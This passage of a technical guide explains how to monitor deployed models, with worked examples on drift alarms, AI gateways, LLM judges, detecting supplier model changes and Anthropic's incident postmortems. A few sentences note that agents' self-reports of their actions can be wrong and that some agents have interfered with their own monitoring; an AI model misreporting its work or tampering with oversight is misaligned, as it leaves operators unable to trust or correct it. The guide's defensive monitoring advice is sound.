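The lender can get its first evidence from missed payments, before the full year has passed. Suppose 3% of its past borrowers had missed a payment by the third month of their loans. If 6% of this spring's borrowers have missed one by the same point, defaults are probably rising too. The loans compared have to be the same age, because a portfolio with many new loans always looks healthy. The comparison also assumes that early missed payments lead to default as often as they used to. If the lender starts offering payment holidays, missed payments may fall while defaults don't. Solozobov reports that the payment company Stripe uses early disputes over card payments in a similar way.

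The shop can get labels within a day by paying people to grade conversations. It should choose the conversations at random instead of grading only those that led to complaints, because complaints give a distorted picture. For example, a customer who wrongly receives a refund is unlikely to complain.

Suppose the assistant normally gives a wrong answer in 2% of conversations, and the shop wants to know if that rises to 4%. With a one-sided test that has a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the number of conversations it has to grade is

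*n* = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal curve values for the 5% false alarm rate and the 80% detection rate. The shop would raise an alarm at 13 wrong answers out of 390. Exact calculation gives that rule a false alarm rate just above 5% and a detection rate of 78%, so the formula is close enough for planning. Smaller changes take many more conversations to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400, whereas a rise from 2% to 6% takes only about 115.

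The required sample size hardly depends on traffic. The shop needs about 390 graded conversations whether it handles 10,000 a week or a million. At three minutes each, grading takes about 20 hours. An LLM judge would be cheaper, but the shop would still need human grades to correct the judge's mistakes. The lender approves about 1,760 loans a week, so two days of loans are enough for the same test, and the labels cost nothing once they arrive.

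A random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 10% of conversations involve refunds, a sample of 400 includes only about 40 of them. The shop can instead grade 200 refund conversations and 200 others, then weight the results by each group's real share of the traffic. Suppose reviewers find 12 wrong answers among the refunds (6%) and two among the rest (1%). The estimated overall error rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%. Dividing 14 by 400 would give 3.5%, more than twice the weighted estimate.

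Sampling this way cuts the margin of error for refunds from about 7 points to about 3, while the margin for the overall rate rises only from about 1.2 points to 1.3. But the shop should keep sampling every group, even those that seem safe, because without labels from a group, it could miss a new fault there.

### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

The 390-case test allows for one look at the results. A team that grades conversations every day will want to look every day, and as with a canary release, repeated looks produce extra false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that avoids this. It follows the *running risk*, which in the shop's case is the average error rate over all conversations since release. It goes off when

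lower bound on the running risk > upper bound on the error rate before release + tolerance

The lower bound keeps the false alarm rate below a set limit, as the sequential test does for canaries, and the tolerance works like the margin at the release gate.

Suppose tests before release put the error rate at no more than 3%, and the tolerance is 1 percentage point. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the live error rate passes 4%. If 30 of the first 500 graded conversations are wrong, the measured rate is 6%, but one common lower bound is about 2.8%, so monitoring continues. If the measured rate stays at 6%, the bound reaches about 4.1% after 2,000 graded conversations and the alarm goes off. The method can use labels that arrive late, but the delay also postpones the alarm.

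Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments show why it is worth measuring errors directly. They altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and monitored a classifier's mistakes. To a person, moving the digits slightly looked the least harmful, so someone checking only the inputs would probably have worried about a different change. Yet moving the digits was the only change they showed that consistently did serious damage to the classifier's accuracy.

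A running average, however, responds slowly to change. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time for a year and then 6% of the time, the average takes another year to reach 4%. The remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. This reacts to recent changes, but it can guarantee only a long average time between false alarms, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise one. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay gets shorter as the harm gets larger.

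The lower bound rises faster with more labels, and software can supply approximate ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the labels of many cases and a few true labels to correct the guesses. Suppose the guesses imply that 5% of 10,000 replies are wrong. On 400 replies that people also graded, the guesses imply 6%, but the people found 4%. The guesses are 2 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 3%. Bad guesses don't invalidate the false alarm limit, because the true labels correct them on average.

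The gain in speed was modest. In one image experiment with one true label and 15 guesses per step, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. A method with no true labels never raised one. The researchers allowed a total false alarm rate of 25%, which is higher than most teams would accept. A lower rate would delay both alarms.

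*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of evidence, a *weighted conformal test martingale*. For each labelled case, the software calculates *p*, roughly the share of earlier cases whose outcomes were at least as surprising. A default by someone with a score of 1% is very surprising, so it gives a low *p*. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

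The software keeps a score that starts at 1. When looking for unusually surprising outcomes, it multiplies the score by 1.5 − *p* for each case. A surprising case with *p* = 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.45, and an ordinary one with *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, so a run of surprising outcomes makes the score grow quickly. If nothing has changed, these factors average 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

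The "weighted" part adjusts the comparison for the current mix of applicants, so a harmless student campaign shouldn't set off the alarm. A second score tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm goes off while the inputs look normal, the likely cause is concept drift. If the inputs have changed too, the current applicants may differ too much from earlier ones for the weights to correct.

On three datasets, Prinster and colleagues' method detected concept drift after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's running test took 537 to 803. Much of that advantage comes from the slow response of the running average in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. When both methods used versions that restart, Prinster and colleagues' was clearly faster on only one of the three datasets. They also corrected their main theorem, which had omitted a necessary assumption. They say the correction doesn't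 affect the experiments, but a team adapting the method to a new kind of drift should use the corrected version.

### Outcomes that the model's decisions hide

Even after a year, the lender knows the outcomes only for people it approved. If a branch mistakenly records monthly income instead of annual income, the model declines nearly all of its applicants, and the lender never gets labels for them. The few people it still approves are exceptionally safe, so the branch's default rate falls, and a monitor based on that rate would show an improvement.

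Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that it systematically biases any evaluation that relies on observed outcomes. It also affects training. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Moreira-Matias and Papakonstantinou (2019) point out that a credit model trained only on accepted applicants performs worse when a lender uses it to screen all applicants.

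Lenders often try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, estimating how declined applicants would have behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a deliberately simple model for this, partly because declined applicants differ from accepted ones and a simple model extrapolates more sensibly. The result is still a guess about behaviour the lender has never seen, so it isn't independent evidence that the original model is right.

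Sometimes other records contain real evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used credit reports to check whether rejected mortgage applicants had fallen behind on other debts 24 months later. This information was available for nearly all of them, and they defaulted more often than approved applicants. That supports the lenders' general judgement, but it doesn't show how any of them would have coped with a mortgage on top of their other debts.

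The most direct solution is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would decline. Suppose a lender earns $70 on a small loan if the borrower repays and loses $630 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even at a default rate of 10%, so it sets its cut-off there. It then approves 400 randomly chosen applicants whose predicted default rates are just above the cut-off and average 12%. If the predictions are right, about 48 will default and the experiment will cost $14 per loan, or $5,600 in total.

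If only about 20 default, the true rate is around 5%, give or take about 2 points. The lender then knows that it has been turning away customers who would have earned it about $35 each, and that it could have kept doing so for years without the experiment.

Exceptions cost much more among applicants with high scores. At a true default rate of 30%, each loan loses $140 on average, so 400 of them would cost $56,000. But a fault like the monthly-income mistake gives high scores to good applicants, so a lender that tests only near the cut-off would miss it. The lender needs relatively few loans to find a large mistake. If 40 applicants with scores of 30% really default 2% of the time, the lender will see about one default instead of the expected 12. If the scores are right, those 40 loans will cost about $5,600.

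A default can also damage a borrower's credit record for years. The lender should keep the loans small and exclude people who clearly can't afford them, even though it then learns nothing about that group. Lending rules may also limit what the lender can do.

The lender has to choose the exceptions at random. If loan officers pick them, they will choose applicants who seem reliable based on information the model doesn't have, and those people will probably repay more often than the rest. The lender should also record each applicant's chance of selection. If it approves one in ten of those just above the cut-off, each exception counts as ten applicants when the lender estimates how the whole group would have behaved.

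When the shop's assistant refuses a refund and the customer gives up, no later outcome shows whether the refusal was right. A reviewer can usually tell from the order record and the policy, so the shop doesn't have to pay doubtful refunds to find out. It only has to include enough refusals in its audit sample.

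## Monitoring language models and agents in live use

The shop can grade only the conversations it has recorded. The usual place to record them is the AI gateway, since every request to the model should pass through it. The gateway can also block a bad message or reply before it is delivered.

### One request through an AI gateway

Suppose a customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant's software sends the message to the gateway with a credential that identifies the software. Microsoft's *Configure AI Gateway in API Management for Azure AI Foundry* describes a set-up in which the gateway checks the credential, applies a token limit and logs the usage. The credential proves that the request came from the assistant, but the shop's order system still has to check whether the customer placed order 4417.

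The gateway gives the request a number and records the time, the requested model and the version of the shop's instructions. It then checks the input, and might mask a card number the customer typed or block a message that tries to override the shop's instructions. Microsoft's gateway can also run prompts through a content filter.

Next, the gateway passes the message to the model. Before replying, the model returns a request to look up order 4417. The assistant's software runs the lookup and sends the result back through the gateway. One customer message can therefore lead to several model calls, with tool calls in between that may not go through the gateway. Some newer products cover both. InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that Microsoft's gateway governs access to models and to tools that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common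 standard for connecting the two. If the shop's gateway handles only model calls, the shop has to log the tool calls itself under the same request number.

The gateway may also switch models. Microsoft lists automatic fallback to another supplier as a way to keep a service running when the first supplier fails. A fallback changes the shop's model without a planned release, so the backup should be the second model that has already passed the release gate, and the log should show which model answered.

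The model then proposes a $40 refund and writes a reply. Ordinary code can check that the order is less than 30 days old and that the lamp cost at least $40. A second model can check the reply for mistakes that are hard to write rules for. If both checks pass, the shop sends the customer the reply and stores the whole exchange.

Log storage can also fail without warning. Journey of the Geek's *Generative AI in Azure for the Generalist*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a logging method that worked well until prompts grew too long and the log cut them off. Chat software usually puts the newest message last, so such a log could keep the shop's standard instructions and lose the customer's question. Sending one very long test message a day and checking that the log kept all of it would reveal the fault.

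### Blocking replies or reviewing them later

Checking replies before customers see them can prevent harm, but it delays every reply checked and sometimes stops good ones. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong. A second model reads every reply and holds 70% of the wrong ones and 3% of the good ones for staff, who spend three minutes on each. The table compares this with checking only replies to refund requests, which make up 10% of all requests and are answered wrongly 6% of the time, and with grading a random sample of replies the next day.

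| Check | Replies delayed per day | Staff time per day | Wrong replies stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply, before sending | 10,000 | 22 hours | 140 of 200 |
| Refund replies only, before sending | 1,000 | 3.5 hours | 42 of 60 |
| 100 random replies, the next day | None | 5 hours | None |

When the second model checks everything, about two-thirds of the replies it holds are fine. Checking only refunds stops nearly twice as many mistakes per hour of staff time, and those are the mistakes that cost the shop money. Checking everything is also difficult because many assistants display a reply word by word as the model writes it. The shop must either make customers wait for the whole reply or check it in pieces, and then customers may read a mistake before the check finds it.

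Reviewing a sample of replies after they are sent is too late for the customers who received them, but it can limit how long a new fault lasts. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the shop needs about four days of reviewing 100 replies a day to detect the change reliably. By then, about 800 more customers have received a wrong answer than would have at the old rate. The advantage of review is that people can notice problems that nobody has written a check for.

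The shop should therefore block bad payments with ordinary code, which takes milliseconds, and use a second model only where a mistake would be expensive. The shop should review a sample of everything else, including replies that passed the blocking check, to learn how many mistakes that check misses.

### What to measure when many replies are acceptable

An LLM judge can grade far more conversations than people can. The shop can act on the scores more easily if it asks the judge narrow questions, such as whether a reply gives a refund period other than 30 days, because a fall in an overall "quality" score could have many causes. People still need to grade some of the same replies because the judge can make the errors described under release testing.

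Complaints come directly from the people affected, but small faults add too few to stand out from the usual number. Suppose the shop receives about 50 complaints a day. If a fault affects 1% of customers and a fifth of them complain, it adds 20 a day, well outside the normal variation of about 7 either way. If the fault affects only 0.2%, it adds four a day, and even a week's total would look fairly normal. Counting complaints separately for each model version and type of request makes a small fault easier to find.

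The shop should also track how often the assistant refuses a request or passes it to staff, and investigate changes in either direction. A rise may mean that a new model is too cautious. A fall may mean that the assistant is paying refunds it should refuse, even if the change looks like better service.

Tool errors are the easiest of these measures to automate because software can count failed look-ups, badly formed requests and repeated calls without a judge. However, a tool call can succeed and still be wrong. For example, the assistant might look up order 4417 and then refund order 4471, and neither tool would return an error.

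To detect that, the shop has to check the whole sequence of actions. Software can require every refund to follow a look-up of the same order in the same conversation. It can add up each customer's refunds, so that three payments of $40 trigger the staff approval required above $100. It can also compare patterns over time. If the assistant used to read the refund policy before 95% of payments and now reads it before 60%, something has changed, even if each payment looks reasonable.

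The action record should come from the tools, because the assistant's own summary of what it did may be wrong. The shop should store that record where the assistant can't edit it, since some agents have interfered with their own monitoring.

Small changes in a model also matter more over long sequences of steps. Leshin, Shah and colleagues point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) that small variations in an agent's early steps can grow into large ones later. If a task requires 30 correct steps in a row, a fall in the success rate per step from 99% to 98% cuts the overall success rate from 74% to 55%. Agents can often repair their own mistakes, so the real fall may be smaller.

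### When the judge itself changes

The judge is usually a supplier's model too, and an update to it can shift the scores when the assistant hasn't changed, or hide a real decline in the assistant. The judge from the release tests approves 90% of correct replies and 30% of wrong ones, so if the assistant is right 98% of the time, the judge approves 88.8% of its replies. If the assistant's accuracy then falls to 93% in the same month that an update makes the judge approve 95% of correct replies and still 30% of wrong ones, the approval rate rises to 90.5%, although the assistant makes more than three times as many mistakes.

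The shop can detect this by having the judge regrade the same few hundred old replies every day. If the grades shift by more than they usually do between runs, the judge has changed. The shop should then use the new judge to regrade a sample of last month's conversations. In this example, the new judge would approve about 94% of last month's replies and 90% of this month's, which reveals the decline.

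Choosing a dated version of the judge helps, but the system behind it can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a code that OpenAI attaches to some replies to identify the system configuration that produced them. They sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 codes over two months. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of its replies. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code means, and many of the differences may have no effect on the answers, but the code changes too often for an alarm on every change to be useful.

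### Detecting a supplier's changes with fixed questions

The shop also needs to know when the assistant's own model changes. A simple test is to ask the same multiple-choice question many times and count the answers. Suppose the shop asks the model to pick a number from 1 to 10. Of 1,000 answers at the start, 600 were 7, 300 were 3 and 100 were other numbers. Of 50 answers today, 18 were 7, 22 were 3 and 10 were other numbers.

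If the model hasn't changed, today's expected counts are about 29, 15 and 5. The chi-square test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over both sets of answers, which gives 12.2. Chance alone would produce a value that high only about 0.2% of the time, so the model, or something around it, has probably changed.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five questions of this kind, with 50 answers to each. They designed the test to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and tried it on all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time on average and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per run. For some models, changes to hidden instructions or settings also triggered the test, and it can't show which kind of change occurred.

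The test has a 5% false alarm rate, so a shop that ran it daily could expect about 18 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues reduce this problem by accumulating evidence over many readings. For each reading, their software collects 800 very short replies to fixed prompts, turns them into embeddings and compares them with the baseline. In trials, it took one reading to detect a change of model family, model version or serving software, or the use of *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. It took 18 readings to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are.

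Leshin and colleagues also monitored several suppliers of the model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every reading from one supplier, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm, while the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. Another supplier, Parasail, triggered an alarm in December and confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. A team that buys from a supplier as changeable as DeepInfra would soon start ignoring the monitor's alarms.

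Other methods are cheaper and more sensitive. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some suppliers return the highest of these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and checks whether the average log probabilities have changed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices in the paper, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking a set of exam questions.

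They monitored 189 services from ten suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No supplier confirmed any of them. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody knows how many were real. The monitor found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, including one of the dated models that Ristea and Mavroudis studied the following year. The two studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that OpenAI's configuration codes can change often without much effect on the model's output.

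Only 23% of the services that Chauvin's team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only the text. With the temperature at zero, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied and the first token varies. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two appears.

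Suppose the shop finds five prompts on which the model answers "A" half the time and "B" the other half, and asks each one three times. An unchanged model will give three identical answers to any one prompt a quarter of the time, but it will do so on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

The researchers used this method on 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The supplier had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per service per year, compared with 0.9 in the earlier study. The researchers deliberately chose cheap services for the newer study, so its rate may not apply to the shop's supplier.

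A supplier that diverts only some requests is harder to detect. If 10% go to a cheaper model, only about 25 of 250 test questions will reach it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. This helps distinguish diversion from a legitimate change of settings, which tends to shift all the replies together. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test questions and send them to the advertised model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). Questions that look like ordinary customer messages are harder to single out.

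None of these tests measures whether the answers have become worse. A change in the model's favourite number is harmless to the shop's customers, and a hardware change may be too. The sensible response to an alarm is to rerun the release tests on the model now in service.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Sometimes even the supplier doesn't know that its model has got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

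| Fault | Dates | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to roll out | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters appeared in replies | 25–28 August (Opus 4 and 4.1); 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet 4) | Some requests on Anthropic's own service |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |

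The routing fault lasted at least 30 days. The fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud's, and was still being rolled out to Amazon's when Anthropic published its account. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than the average user, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

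Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late August. The company was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests greatly worsened the routing fault. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

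A rough calculation shows why an average score could miss the routing fault. If the wrong server cut the share of good answers from 90% to 70%, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall share would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, would take about 220,000 graded answers. At the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, about 600 would be enough. Fixed questions sent from outside could also have missed the fault in early August, when only about two in 250 would have reached a wrong server.

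Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and began building tools to investigate users' reports while preserving their privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

Visible failures are much easier to notice. In June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic posted a public notice at 17:29 (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). During an outage in September, Anthropic posted a notice seven minutes after the errors began (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026).

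### Anthropic's second account, in April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributed another decline to three separate changes, this time in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort after tests showed much shorter waits and only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an update that should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

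The second change got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. That is encouraging for automated review, although one bug is very little evidence.

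Users reported problems in both years, and Anthropic initially found it hard to distinguish their reports from normal variation. The continuous tests it promised in 2025 would not necessarily have caught the 2026 faults. Those faults did not affect the API through which other companies call Claude, so sending fixed questions there would not have revealed them. A monitor has to test the product that customers use, including its instructions, its memory and how it behaves when someone returns after a break.

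One customer looked for evidence in the agent's action records. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions and complained publicly on 2 April. She dated the decline to February, whereas the earliest change in Anthropic's account came in March. Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete, or something about her own work may have changed. Either way, her analysis was far more useful to an investigator than a general complaint that Claude had got worse. Some other customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026).

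Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will test every change to the standard instructions on each model, and use a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality.

### Privacy limits on reading logs

Anthropic's privacy rules made the 2025 faults harder to investigate. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. Relaxing the rules would have sped up the investigation, but engineers would then have read the conversations of people who had never agreed to that.

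The shop has a smaller version of the same problem, since its logs contain names, addresses and complaints about purchases. It can mask this information before storage, but if it deletes the order numbers, a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant refunded the right order. If it instead replaces each order number with the same code each time it appears, the reviewer can see that the assistant looked up order A and refunded order B without knowing whose orders they were.

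An LLM judge can read every conversation and report only totals, so fewer employees see private messages. But if an outside supplier runs the judge, the supplier receives the messages. The shop also has to decide how long to keep its logs. If it deletes them all after 30 days and a customer disputes a refund after 60, nobody can check what the assistant said. A reasonable compromise is to keep disputed and refund conversations longer than the rest.

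### Traffic outside the gateway and gateway failures

A gateway can monitor only the requests that reach it. A developer might call the supplier directly from a test script that later becomes part of the product, or an employee might paste customer messages into a personal chatbot account. The gateway's reports would look normal in both cases.

The shop can prevent most direct calls by keeping the supplier's keys in the gateway and blocking other connections to the supplier. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends firewalls, gateways and separated networks for such access control, although it doesn't measure how well they work. The shop should also compare the supplier's bill with its own logs. If the supplier charges for 520 million tokens and the gateway recorded 480 million, about 8% of the usage bypassed the gateway. Usage through personal accounts won't appear on the bill, so the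 shop also needs a clear staff policy and an approved tool that people are willing to use.

A gateway that handles all traffic is also a single point of failure. If the model and the gateway are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the assistant will be down for about 86 minutes a month, compared with 43 without the gateway. Running two copies of the gateway helps, but a bad setting applied to both will still stop the service.

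A gateway that holds every supplier's key is also an attractive target. LiteLLM is an open-source package that many organisations use as an AI gateway. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports that two versions released in March 2026 contained code that stole passwords, cloud credentials and keys. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, says the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations. According to Willison (2026), the attack seems to have begun with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own software.

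The shop can reduce the damage from such an attack by installing only versions it has checked, giving each application its own key with a spending limit, and replacing keys regularly. It also has to decide whether the gateway should let requests through when a check stops working, which keeps the assistant available but means it can do more harm, or block them all, which leaves customers without answers. Until the check works again, the shop could let the assistant keep answering delivery questions and send every refund request to staff.

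## Turning alerts into review, retraining or shutdown

The shop can decide in advance to send refund requests to staff whenever a check is down. It should also plan its responses to other alerts, so that whoever is on duty knows what each alarm means and who may act on it. Naveed and colleagues found that software usually detects problems and sends alerts automatically, while people still do most of the work of finding the cause. The automatic responses in their sources were mainly blocking bad outputs and retraining the model, but there are milder options.

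### Who does what, and how quickly

The table gives possible rules for the lender and the shop. The limits are only illustrations.

| Reading | Response | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PSI for income reaches 0.15 and nothing else has changed | Make a note and look again | One week | Data scientist |
| Reviewers find 13 wrong answers in 390 conversations | Read more conversations and find the cause | One working day | Head of customer service |
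| Refunds per hour reach three times the usual number | Restrict the service: staff handle all refunds | Immediately | Software; the engineer on duty can reverse it |
| Early missed payments double and the data is sound | Tighten the cut-off, then retrain | Two days for the cut-off, a month for the new model | Head of credit risk |
| The assistant shows a customer someone else's order | Shut the assistant down | 15 minutes | Any engineer on duty can stop it; only a senior manager can restart it |

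The time limit should depend on how fast the damage grows and what a false alarm costs. Suppose a fault makes the assistant pay 15 wrong $40 refunds an hour, a loss of $600 an hour. The shop gets about 42 refund requests an hour, and having staff handle them all would take about two hours of work and cost perhaps $50. Sending them to staff saves money if at least one alarm in 12 is real, so the software can do it without asking anyone. If an urgent alert needs a person and nobody answers in time, the software should take the safer action.

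The lender can't shut its model down so easily. It gets about 285 applications a day, and reviewing them by hand at 20 minutes each would take staff 95 hours a day. The lender needs a fallback, such as a few simple rules that approve only the safest applicants.

Fast responses also depend on fast checks. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rates the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerts the safety and security teams to possible problems.

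The people on duty need access to their tools as well as the authority to act. *Code Orange* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that the company's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed during two outages in late 2025. Cloudflare then set up backup access for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff (Cloudflare, 2026).

### When a monitor stops working

A crashed monitor sends no alerts, so it can look as if nothing is wrong. To catch this, the shop can run a known bad reply, such as one that promises refunds for 90 days, through the check every hour. If the reply passes, an alarm should go off. The lender's drift report should include the number of applications the software read, because a report on zero applications may show no drift.

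While a check is down, a system *fails open* if it lets requests through and *fails closed* if it blocks them. Since its outages, Cloudflare has preferred to *fail stale*, meaning it keeps using the last settings that worked. If no such settings exist, it decides case by case whether reduced service is better than no service. It chose to fail open for its bot-detection model because it considers letting traffic through much better than downtime.

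On average, failing open seems better for the shop's refund replies too. About 6% of them are wrong and the check catches 70% of those, so an hour without the check would let out about two extra wrong replies. Blocking all refund replies for that hour would make 42 customers wait. But those averages apply only if the check failed by accident. Someone who can crash it with an unusual message could collect refunds until somebody noticed. This risk is the reason to make payments fail closed, even if answers about deliveries fail open.

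### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Suppose a much larger shop handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones.

- Bad requests flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- Healthy requests flagged: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are real: 90 / 5,090 ≈ 1.8%

Reading all the flags at three minutes each takes about 255 hours, or 32 people working full days. Catching every bad request would raise the share of real flags only to 2%. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one healthy request in 11,000.

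In a test where half the cases were bad, more than 99% of the same monitor's flags would be real, compared with about 65% if 1% of the shop's requests were bad. Buyers therefore need to know how common the faults were in the seller's test, and should recalculate the share of real flags for their own traffic.

A second, slower check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it examines only the 5,090 flagged requests, keeps 90% of the real faults and wrongly keeps 2% of the healthy requests. That leaves 81 real faults and 100 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining flags are real and reviewers need about nine hours. However, the two checks together miss 19 faults, compared with 10 for the first check alone.

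However, the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If both are language models that misclassify the same kinds of message, the second might wrongly keep 30% of the healthy requests instead of 2%. That would leave about 1,500 false alarms, and only 5% of the flags would be real. The shop should measure the second check's error rates on requests that the first has flagged, since its results on ordinary traffic could be much better.

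Combining signals also works for drift alerts. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial technology team that had too many false alarms. The team now treats a shift as important only if several signals change together, for example if an input has more missing values and the model's predictions also change.

### Fitting the queue to the reviewers

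Grouping flags saves time when many have the same cause. Suppose the monitor raises 2,000 flags because it mistakes the 60-day warranty on a new help page for a wrong refund period. A reviewer could spot the pattern after reading 20. The shop should then correct the rule and rerun the check on all 2,000 rather than dismiss the other 1,980, because a few may contain real faults.

The shop can then rank the remaining flags by expected loss, which is the chance that a flag is real multiplied by the cost if it is. A $200 refund with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $10. A delivery answer with a 20% chance of being wrong, at a cost of $5, has an expected loss of $1, so reviewers should check the refund first even though it is less likely to be wrong. They should also read a few randomly chosen flags from the bottom of the list, since otherwise nobody would find out if the ranking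 was wrong.

Even a small excess of work builds up. If 181 flags arrive each day and reviewers can handle 160, 630 will be waiting after 30 days, about four days' work. A fault that needs attention within an hour could be anywhere in that backlog. The shop has to hire reviewers, raise the threshold or state which flags it will leave unread. Raising the threshold means missing more faults, but the shop can estimate how many.

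### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had this problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

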